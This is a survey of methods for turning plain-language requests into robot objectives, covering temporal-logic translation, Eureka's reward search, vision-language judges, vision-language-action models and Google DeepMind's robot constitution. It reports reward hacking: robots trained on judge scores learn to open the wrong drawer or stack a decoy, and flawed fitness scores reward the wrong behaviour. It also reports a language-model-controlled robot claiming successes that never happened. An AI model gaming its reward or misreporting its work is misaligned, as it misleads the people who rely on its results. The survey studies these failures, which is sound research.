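*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with multiple-choice questions. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the questions cover whether the robot must visit somewhere, whether it must avoid somewhere, and which place belongs to each requirement. A small model selects the answers, and a fixed program assembles them into a formula that is always grammatical. For more complicated sentences, the model builds the formula level by level, starting from the outermost operator, and fills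 every open position on a level in a single pass.

The researchers count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula. On instructions for a simulated mine rover, their translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they had fine-tuned for the job. That ratio would be the same whether the translator made 1 error per 100 instructions and the language model made 3.6, or they made 10 and 36, but the difference matters for a robot near people. The translator also doesn't ask the user for clarification, so a wrong formula can reach the robot unnoticed.

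A translation that counts as correct can still add a requirement the speaker did not mean. In one of Schön and colleagues' examples, a robot that has been at street 5 must keep out of parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. They translate this with the standard "until", which also requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually. The speaker might only want to keep the robot out of the parking lot. A weaker version of "until" would express that, but the English sentence is compatible with both.

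Users could also compare results instead of describing what they want. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) imagine a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The user looks at two sequences of visits and says whether one is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. An algorithm works out both the goals and their ranking from these answers. The usual way of learning a reward from comparisons gives every result a number, so it cannot represent two results as incomparable.

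Rahmani and Fu's algorithm provably recovers the smallest correct model of the user's preferences if the comparisons are informative enough. But they proved that deciding whether a model of a given size fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The user also has to judge sequences of events that the robot has already labelled, such as "tulip, then daisy", so the comparisons depend on the same detectors as a written formula.

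## A sentence turned into a reward by a language model

A language model can translate a sentence into the code of a reward function, as well as into a logical formula. A person describes the task in ordinary words, and the model selects what to measure and how much each measurement counts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known system of this kind, *Eureka*, around OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it on simulated robots.

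### How Eureka finds a reward

Eureka receives a sentence, such as a request to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a program can measure. It can also call a fitness score, F, which is a program that rates how well a trained policy does the task. The search then runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Each returns a total and the separate value of every term in it.
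2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. The system calculates F for each policy and picks the reward whose policy scored highest.
4. It writes a text summary of that training run, listing F and the value of every term at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 rewards before choosing one.

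The summary comes with general advice for GPT-4, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes during training. One reward for the humanoid added e^v for its forward speed v and e^h for the height h of its torso. At 5 metres per second the speed term is 148, while the height term is only 3.3 with the torso at 1.18 metres. In the summary, the height term stayed near 3.27 as the speed term climbed past 200. GPT-4 changed the terms to e^(v/5) and e^(h/10), which are 2.7 and 1.1 at the same speed and height, and subtracted a term for energy use. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

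### Comparison with expert rewards

The test covered 29 tasks and 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator, and the other 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other. The researchers who designed the tasks had also written rewards for them. Eureka matched or beat these on all nine of the simulator's tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones, or 83 per cent of the total. The paper's abstract says that Eureka outperformed the experts on that share of tasks, but the figure includes ties.

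The average margin was 52 per cent, on a scale that compares both rewards with training directly on F:

normalised score = (Eureka − direct) / |expert − direct|

If direct training scores 2, the expert's reward 4 and Eureka's 5, the normalised score is 3/2 = 1.5, an improvement of 50 per cent. A few tasks gave extremely high values, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

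The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it selected its rewards by the same score used in the final comparison, and the experts' rewards did not go through as large a search. The search seems to have mattered more than GPT-4's first attempts, because the best rewards from the first round were on average worse than the experts'.

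When the researchers removed the term-by-term summary from the feedback and reported only F, the average normalised score on the simulator's nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, with larger losses for robots with more to control. Writing 32 rewards at once also worked less well than writing 16 and then revising the best.

The reward code GPT-4 wrote did not always match its description. For a hand that had to turn an object, GPT-4 added a "penalty" for spinning the object too fast. When the speed ω exceeds 5, the reward subtracts e^(−10(ω − 5)). That is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the penalty nearly disappears at the speeds it was supposed to discourage. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the search kept the term. Reward code has the advantage that people can read it, but an automatic search does not require anyone to do so.

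### What people still wrote

Eureka automated reward shaping by searching for the reward R that maximises F(policy trained on R), where F defines success at the task. The language model chose the terms of R, their mathematical form and their weights, and revised them after each round. People wrote F, the simulator, the task sentence and the settings of the learning algorithm.

This still saves the designer a lot of work. For most of the two-handed tasks, F is a one-line test that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such a test is easy to write but usually too sparse to learn from, as the Lego experiments showed. With Eureka, a designer could write only the test for "stacked" and let the search find the intermediate rewards.

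The sentence influences what GPT-4 writes, but the fitness score, F, determines which reward the search keeps. If F is wrong, the search will favour rewards that teach the wrong behaviour. One of the two-handed tasks is described as pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, but F, which came with the benchmark, is 1 whenever the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. By this measure, Eureka raised the success rate from 11 to 91 per cent with one round of revision to the expert's reward. Another task is described as closing an open door, but F is 1 when the handle distance is more than 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open.

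The prompt also limits GPT-4 to variables that the simulator provides. If the simulator records a pear's position and weight but not its bruises, no wording of the shopkeeper's request will produce a penalty for bruising it.

Ma and colleagues ran one experiment without F. A person watched the humanoid run and commented in everyday language, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each comment. Twenty students then compared videos of this humanoid and the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran slightly slower but looked safer and more stable. F had measured only speed. Commenting let the person add something the original sentence left out, but it required them to watch every version.

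### DrEureka: from the simulator to a real robot

A high score in simulation can come from movements that a real machine can't carry out. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used the original Eureka method to train a four-legged Unitree Go1 to walk at 2 metres per second. The simulated robot reached 1.83 metres per second, but the real one made no forward progress.

DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task sentence. For the walking robot, it asks for steady and smooth movement, a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, and legs that stay within their joint limits. GPT-4 turned this into a product of five terms:

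R = e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5g) × L × e^(−0.1a)

Here v is the forward speed, h the height of the torso, g its tilt and a the change in the robot's action since the last step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. At 1.8 metres per second with the torso at 0.30 metres, the first two terms are 0.82 each, so the reward is 0.67 if everything else is perfect. If one joint goes past its limit, the reward for that step is 0, however well the robot is walking. This resembles the "and" in the toast formula, but the robot maximises a total over many steps, so it can get 0 on a few of them and still have a high total.

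DrEureka also uses domain randomisation, as the training of the Rubik's Cube hand did. It changes one physical property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 chooses narrower ranges within these limits, and the robot trains again with them. For friction, the policy worked at values from 0 to 10, and in one configuration GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5. The researchers generated 16 configurations and tested all of them on the real robot.

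| How the robot was trained | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without the safety instruction | 1.83 | 0 |
| Safety instruction, fixed physics | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Safety instruction and GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | – | 1.66 |
| Experts' reward and ranges | – | 1.32 |

When GPT-4 had to choose ranges without the recorded limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved in jerky, dangerous ways, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. The method also worked on a robot hand that had to keep turning a cube for 20 seconds. The average DrEureka policy turned it further than the experts' policy (4.67 radians against 3.24) but dropped it sooner. The best of the 16 turned it 9.39 radians, but the researchers had to try them all on the real hand to find it.

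They also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no expert reward. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held it on a horizontal leash, and for more than four minutes in outdoor demonstrations.

The instructions Ma and colleagues wrote contain a good deal of engineering knowledge, although they describe the method as working without human supervision. The prompt for the walking robot gives the torso height, and the one for the yoga ball includes a recommended weight of about 0.00001 for any term based on motor torque. People also wrote the fitness scores. "Safety" mostly meant stable movement that would not burn out the motors. None of the instructions mentioned bystanders or breakable objects, so this work does not show whether a language model can turn the shopkeeper's ban on hurting people into a reward.

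### A model that watches the robot

Outside a simulator, a person or program has to judge the result from camera images. Researchers increasingly use vision-language models for this task. These models take images and text as input and answer in words. The model receives a video of the robot and the instruction, and its assessment becomes the reward.

The simplest verdict is yes or no, but such models can accept failed attempts as successes. *VLAW* (2026), which uses a learned simulator to improve a robot's policy, reports a considerable number of false positives when a small model judged attempts with a yes or no. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8 sharply reduced the false positives. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, but this matters less when there are plenty of attempts to choose from.

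A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a robot that has nearly finished from one that has undone its earlier work. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that score progress during the task instead. One of these models is Robometer. In examples from its paper (*Robometer*, 2026), the predicted progress falls when the robot drops an object and levels off when the robot stalls.

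In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of such judges. They had 22 vision-language models rate 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robot, from 1 for no progress to 5 for success. No model did well on every kind of task. The researchers also trained two judges, which came first and fourth despite being much smaller than some of the other models.

Training a judge requires examples of failure, but collections of robot videos mostly show successes. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from successful videos by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not followed, or by cutting the video off before the end. For example, a video of a robot putting an apple in a bowl becomes a failure when it is paired with an instruction to put a pear in the bowl.

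They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the correct one. In three simulated tasks, judges with smaller errors produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On real robots, the larger of their two judges led to more successful policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but human ratings worked better.

But a low average error can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a judge rates nine videos correctly and gives the tenth, in which the robot picks up the wrong fruit, a 5 instead of a 1. The judge's average error is only 0.4, but a robot trained on its ratings can get the top rating for picking up the wrong fruit.

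### Training a robot to satisfy the judge

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in both Robometer and the larger RoboReward judge. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The arm's starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. The researchers then trained copies of this policy further on different rewards, with three to five runs for each.

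| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, all three rewards appeared to work. The effect carried over to a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before the extra training to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measure. The difference between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly clear that training on Robometer led to more of these failures, though how many more is uncertain.

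Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. If one picks a success and a failure at random, the success gets the higher score with a probability of 0.85, where 0.5 would be chance. This figure combines two kinds of failure:

A = λ × A(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × A(other failures)

λ is the share of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, which was 0.17 before the extra training. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures with a probability of only 0.539, barely better than chance. The formula implies about 0.91 for the other failures, in which the arm mostly achieved very little. Because these were so common, they dominated the overall figure.

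The same imbalance explains why both outcomes increased. The training method rewards high scores but also penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best policy under these conditions changes the original probability p₀ of each attempt x to

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where r is the judge's score and a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose the judge gives 0.6 to both successes and wrong-drawer failures and 0.1 to everything else, and β is 0.5 (these numbers are invented). Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14 to 25 per cent, and the remaining failures drop from 69 to 45 per cent. The wrong drawer doesn't need to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the clumsy attempts it replaces.

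In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The check requires only attempts by the untrained policy, but somebody must think of the wrong-object failure before they can look for it.

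A stricter threshold might not help here. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, the prediction exceeded 0.6 in 89 per cent of the failures involving the wrong drawer, but in only 73 per cent of the real successes.

The researchers' own repair changes the images instead. A program renders each attempt again with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. An arm that opens the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. The training took place in simulation, where a program can move objects back, which would be harder to do in real camera images. The repair would also hide some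 of the damage that the shopkeeper wants to prevent. If the robot knocks over a melon while reaching for a pear, the new images show the melon back in its place, and nothing in them would lower the score.

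## Plain-language instructions to a robot trained on demonstrations

A person can also give a sentence directly to the robot's policy, without first turning it into a reward or formula. Vision-language-action models work this way. Among the best documented is π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, a successor to the Pi0 model that forgot so little in the lifelong-learning tests. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) had robots running the model tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data.

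Many systems before RT-2 (2023) used two models. In SayCan (2022), a language model chose the next step in words and a separate policy carried it out. RT-2 retrained a vision-language model to control the robot directly, so that knowledge from the web could help the robot act.

### From a sentence to a movement

The robot has two arms on a wheeled base and four cameras. When someone types "put the dishes in the sink", π0.5 works in two steps:

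1. From the instruction and the images of all four cameras, it writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate".
2. From the subtask, the images of three cameras and the positions of the joints, it calculates the next 50 target positions, which cover one second of movement.

The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the model calculates the next targets. It updates the subtask less often. Black and colleagues write the two steps as a product of probabilities:

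π(a, s | o, l) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, l)

Here l is the instruction, s the subtask, o the observation and a the movement. The factor that produces the movement contains s but not l, so the user's words affect the movement only through the subtask. If the shopkeeper says "put the pears in the crate, and mind that they're very ripe" and the model shortens this to "pick up the pear", the warning never reaches the part that closes the gripper.

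In mock homes, the robot did better with its own subtasks than with those an expert gave it live. It did worst when GPT-4 chose the subtasks from a list, so general knowledge of language evidently could not replace training on robot data.

### Learning from recordings

π0.5 learns by behaviour cloning, which here means making the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the observation and the instruction:

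maximise the average of log π(a | o, l) over the recordings.

For the movements, the final model uses a method called flow matching. During training, a program mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives x and predicts ω − a, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the recorded target for one joint is 0.8, the noise is 0.2 and τ is 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 and the correct answer is −0.6, so a prediction of −0.5 has a loss of 0.01. To produce a new movement, the robot starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, subtracting a tenth of the network's prediction each time. With perfect predictions, a starting value of 0.2 would end at 0.8. The random start is useful because people do the same job in different ways. If half of them lift a mug by the handle and half by the rim, the robot can do one or the other, whereas a plain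 average would put the gripper in between.

Training needs no reward because the recording supplies the correct action for every moment. People still judge what counts as good when they select the recordings. For example, Black and colleagues kept only successful attempts below a certain length for the last stage of training.

The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

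### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes, with ten trials per task. The robot had to put things in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket or dishes in a sink. Each task often took two to five minutes. The robot succeeded consistently in all three homes.

In a larger comparison, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one also trained on data from the test homes. This is good evidence that an unfamiliar room was no longer a serious handicap for these tasks, though the robot still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly for no reason.

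The scores measure partial progress. In the dishes task, the robot gets one point for each of four items it picks up and another for each it puts in the sink, and it loses no points for chipping a plate. A robot that lifts all four items and puts them back on the counter would score 50 per cent.

Another test checked whether the robot followed instructions such as "put the scissors in the drawer" when it had five objects to choose from. The researchers placed the named object further away than the others, so that reaching for the nearest one would fail. A robot that could not understand the instruction should pick the right object about 20 per cent of the time. π0.5 picked it much more often than π0 did, and slightly more often than an improved version of π0 trained only on robot data. Training on pictures and text from the web helped most with kinds of object that were missing from the robot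 data, such as funnels and pill bottles.

### Succeeding without the instruction

Most tests don't take this precaution, so a robot can do well on them by recognising the scene. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on camera images alone and tested it, also without instructions, on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

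The reason is a matter of probability. A model that receives only the images v can at best learn the average behaviour over all the instructions l that might accompany them:

p(a | v) = Σ p(a | v, l) × p(l | v), summed over the possible instructions.

If a scene always comes with the same instruction, p(l | v) is 1 for that instruction and 0 for all others. The sum then equals p(a | v, l), so the instruction adds no information beyond the image, and the network can minimize the imitation loss without using it. If a scene instead contains four kinds of fruit and the user is equally likely to ask for any of them, a robot that ignores the instruction would be right only a quarter of the time.

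The 3-point gap shows that this test could hardly have detected whether the model given instructions ignored them. Researchers get clearer evidence by changing the instructions while keeping the scene the same.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested a model that had learned one of LIBERO's household tasks, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When the instruction was only "xxx" or a random string of letters, the robot arm made nearly the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle and kept the original instruction, the gripper closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood.

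A sensible instruction can fail in the same way if it is unusual for the scene. Instead of following it, the robot repeats the behaviour it practised in that scene, or takes the object it handled most often in training. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) calls this a counterfactual failure and found it in many of the leading models.

Some models clearly do respond to words. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) altered the instructions given to π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO in five ways. He used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see which parts change the output. Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was blank, and especially when it contained a wrong direction. They reacted comparatively little to rephrasing, as they should, but also when the instruction named an object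 that wasn't there, which is undesirable. A strong internal reaction is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct movement, since a blank instruction could change what the robot does without making it stop and wait.

A robot that picks the right task may still ignore instructions about how to do it. Told to put a pear in a crate and hold it by the stem end, for example, it may move the pear but grip it somewhere else. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes these two abilities and finds that current models don't reliably show the second, even when designed to follow language more closely. It suggests that the cause is the training data, where instructions vary little and mostly serve to identify the task. The original LIBERO experiments are consistent with this, since small networks there learned about as well from "Task 5" as from a description.

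Instructions about how to do a job, such as "gently", "not that crate" and "keep away from the customer", matter a good deal in a greengrocer's shop.

### Making the words count

*When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a remedy that needs no change to the recordings. The robot calculates each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

movement = a₀ + w(a₁ − a₀)

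Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ the movement with it, and w a number above 1. In an invented example, the gripper would move 10 cm to the left, towards a mug, without the instruction, and 8 cm to the left with the instruction "take the bowl". With w at 6, the gripper moves 10 + 6 × (8 − 10) = −2 cm, or 2 cm to the right, towards the bowl. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports that the method reduces counterfactual failures, but it can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. If the two movements are identical, as they nearly were for the salad dressing, multiplying their difference by w still gives zero.

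Physical Intelligence changed the training instead. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the model much more than a sentence. A prompt can contain:

- the task and the current subtask, in words;
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates;
- the length of the attempt, a quality rating from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake.

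During training, the last group describes what happened in each recording. The prompt labels clumsy and failed attempts as such, so the model can learn from them without copying them in use. In use, the prompt always asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than most recordings of that task. People rated the quality and marked the mistakes, which is a form of scoring, but the model receives the scores as input and does not maximise them.

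Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 follows instructions that contradict its training data. In the data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the test instruction was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the researchers had only collected data for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and an intermediate model on these tests. It also did better on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, and on indirect requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". The generated pictures further improved its performance on the indirect requests.

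The reversed tasks are a convincing test because a robot can't pass them by recognising the scene. But the company tested its own model and compared it with its own earlier ones. And much of the new information about how to do a task comes as ratings and pictures, so the results don't show that a user could get the same control with an ordinary sentence.

### Rewards return for reliability

Imitation has a ceiling. The robot can at best do as well as the recordings, and its small errors compound. For jobs such as making coffee all day, Physical Intelligence brought back a reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, let the robot practise a task, had people judge each attempt, and trained the model on the results. The reward is the same for every task:

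- 0 at the last step, if the attempt succeeded;
- −C at the last step, if it failed, where C is a large number;
- −1 at every other step.

The total is therefore higher for faster successes and very low for failures. Whether the task involves coffee or shirts, all knowledge of it comes from the people who decide if an attempt succeeded.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. While things are going well, its prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left. The method then rates each action by its advantage, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the change in the prediction. Suppose the network predicts −500 and the robot works for 50 steps, at a cost of 50. If the prediction is then −400, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is −50 + (−400) − (−500) = 50. If the robot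 has dropped the cup and the prediction is −600, the advantage is −150. (These numbers are invented, and the real system rescales its predictions.)

The model trains by imitation on all the attempts, good and bad, with an extra line of text indicating whether the advantage was above a threshold. When the robot works, it receives the "positive" version of this line. Experts could take over the arms when something was going wrong, and the researchers marked all these corrections as positive.

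| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections in each | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

For espresso and for a wider range of laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The starting model in these comparisons had already trained on demonstrations of the same task, so the gains came from practice and corrections.

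The earlier policy often folded the shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers rewarded only folds with the collar up, and practice nearly eliminated the mistake without a new demonstration.

This reward is much simpler than the shaped rewards for the Lego arm, but whoever sets C still has to decide how much time a failure is worth. Suppose a faster technique saves 100 steps per attempt but raises the failure rate by one percentage point. Under the formula, it gains 100 and loses 0.01 × C, so it is worthwhile if C is below 10,000.

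The raters decide what counts as a failure. For espresso, this included spilling the coffee or dropping the metal filter holder. For pears, a rater would have to include bruises, which may not show until the next day. This reward would favor gripping harder if that made the robot faster and the damage stayed invisible. Amin and colleagues note that their system depends on people to label attempts, intervene and reset the scene. A shopkeeper would have to judge the fruit and unpack the crates after every attempt.

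### What an instruction leaves out

Ordinary requests leave much of the job unstated. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) lists seven ways people refer to objects in a kitchen, including "the third drawer down", "the silverware drawer" and "the knife", meaning the one they have just used. Verbs are no more precise, since cooking a potato and cooking dinner have little in common.

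A system that plans in words can also misread such requests. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), a language model controlled a simulated household robot by choosing among fixed skills such as moving, grabbing and placing. It completed some structured tasks but also reported successes that had not happened.

When an instruction leaves out a detail, a model like π0.5 does whatever people did in similar recordings. "Fold the T-shirt" doesn't mention the collar, so the demonstrations and later the raters determined which way it faced. If demonstrators in other shops always put bananas in a basket, the robot will probably do the same in this one. The shopkeeper may never learn that there was a choice, because the robot doesn't ask.

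An instruction also teaches the robot nothing lasting, because the network's weights stay the same however often the shopkeeper repeats it. Coaching comes closest to teaching by words. Ai and colleagues describe a person talking π0.7 through an unfamiliar task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A record of such spoken steps can then train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, after which the robot can do the job without the coach. But a person has to pick the task and know the steps. The same is true of the service in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which lets other companies adapt its latest models by uploading data and training on it. Neither method can use an instruction like "Learn whatever you can about handling fruit" until somebody breaks it down into tasks. Left alone at night with no instruction, the robot might repeat whatever job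 the scene suggests, as the arm did with the salad dressing.

Prohibitions such as "Never hurt anyone" work less well, because there is no recording of them to imitate. The demonstrators presumably avoided hitting people, and the robot may copy their care in similar situations, but its training doesn't distinguish movements they avoided because they were dangerous from movements they had no use for. The shopkeeper could add the ban to every instruction, but it would be just one more remark about how to do the job. π0.5 could also lose the ban when it translates the instruction into a subtask. There is no check after that, because the model sends its target positions directly to the motor controllers, without separate collision detection.

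π0.7 was better than its predecessors at putting dishes in the rubbish when someone asked it to. But a robot that follows odd instructions more faithfully will also follow harmful ones, unless something other than the instruction stops it.

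## Written rules about what to avoid: Google DeepMind's robot constitution

π0.7 got its tasks from people. In AutoRT, a Google DeepMind project, robots in office buildings proposed their own, as the fruit robot would have to do at night. A language model then checked each proposal against a written list of rules, which the researchers called a robot constitution. As Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues explain in *AutoRT* (2024), the aim was to record varied attempts for training other robots, with far fewer people than robots.

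### How AutoRT chose a task

Each robot had an arm, a camera and usually a wheeled base, and repeated the same cycle:

1. It drove to a place where its map showed objects it could probably handle.
2. A vision-language model described the camera image in words and named five objects.
3. A language model received this description together with the rules and proposed a list of tasks.
4. A language model received the rules again and either rejected each task or assigned it to a fixed picking program, to the RT-2 model, or to a person who steered the arm remotely.
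5. The system drew one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.
6. A program scored how much the recording differed from earlier ones.

The rules came in four groups. The first adapted the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: a robot must not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey orders. Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues reversed the two because people were likely to request things that would damage the robot. The second group covered safety and included "This robot shall not interact with objects that are sharp, such as a knife." The third described the robot's body, which had one arm and could lift nothing heavier than a book. The fourth was a single rule that a user could fill in with a request, such as "collect gardening tasks".

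That slot lets a user tell a robot what to practise without listing the tasks. In a test with 75 proposals, 61 per cent fitted the user's wish, against 28 per cent when the researchers left the wish out.

Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. More than 20 robots worked at once, and each person watched three to five of them. The picking program made most of the attempts and succeeded in 21 per cent of them. RT-2 succeeded in under 5 per cent of its attempts and the remote operators in 82 per cent of theirs.

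### What the filter missed

Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposals by hand and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of these (55 per cent), along with 28 acceptable tasks. Acceptable tasks made up 88 per cent of all the proposals and 93 per cent of those that passed the filter. The 14 unsuitable tasks that passed all went to remote operators, who refused to do them.

The researchers then set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and varied the prompt that produced the proposals.

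| Prompt for proposing tasks | Acceptable before filtering | Acceptable after filtering with the rules | Unsuitable tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for harmful tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 | 34 of 36 |
| Contains no rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 | 35 of 41 |
| Contains the rules | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 15 |

The rules helped, since a filter without them caught at most 29 per cent of the unsuitable tasks. But the filter was worst at catching tasks that a model had proposed with the rules already in its prompt. This is probably because the obvious cases were gone, and a model that misjudges a task when proposing it may misjudge it again when checking it. Before filtering, a model proposed tidying a desk by unplugging a cable from the electronics and coiling it up, although the rules excluded electrical objects.

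Google DeepMind (2024) described the constitution as "safety-focused prompts", which is accurate. The rules are text that the model receives before it answers, and nothing forces the answer to comply. Ahn and colleagues therefore used safeguards that did not depend on language:

- A robot stopped moving when the force on its joints exceeded a threshold.
- Anyone could stop it with a physical emergency button.
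- Each robot had to stay inside a set area.
- A person kept every robot in sight unless a barrier surrounded it.
- Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand.

Some of these would be hard to copy in a greengrocer's shop, where nobody is watching at night.

The force threshold matters because the constitution applied only to the choice of task, and the programs that moved the arm never received the rules. "Pick up the cup" complies with every rule, but a clumsy attempt can still knock the cup off the table. The success rates don't show how many of the failures damaged anything. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots controlled by AI models, adds that resetting the scene after each attempt doesn't show that a robot can recover from a physical mistake. Google's later robots also combine both kinds of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that considers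 safety before it acts, with separate low-level systems for things like avoiding collisions.

### Rules made from pictures and accident reports

Ahn and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, so the list covered only what they had thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to describe possible accidents and write rules to prevent them. Semantic safety here means common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

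They started with harmless photographs from homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then generated a role for the robot and several good and bad instructions, along with rules against the bad ones. The role matters because cutting a table leg with a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler robot clearing the table. For text-only scenarios, a model rewrote reports from American hospital emergency departments, such as one about a man who grabbed a hot flat iron.

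The resulting ASIMOV benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of the answers. The scores for agreement with human judgement are based on those 1,140.

To build a constitution, a language model went through the list of rules and added each one only if it said something new and did not conflict ethically with those already chosen. It could then amend each rule:

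1. Invent a situation in which following the rule would be wrong.
2. Rewrite the rule to cover that situation.
3. Repeat until no further problem turns up, or for a set number of rounds.

For example, a robot that may never injure a human can't cut into a patient to perform life-saving surgery. The amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

### Agreement with human judgement

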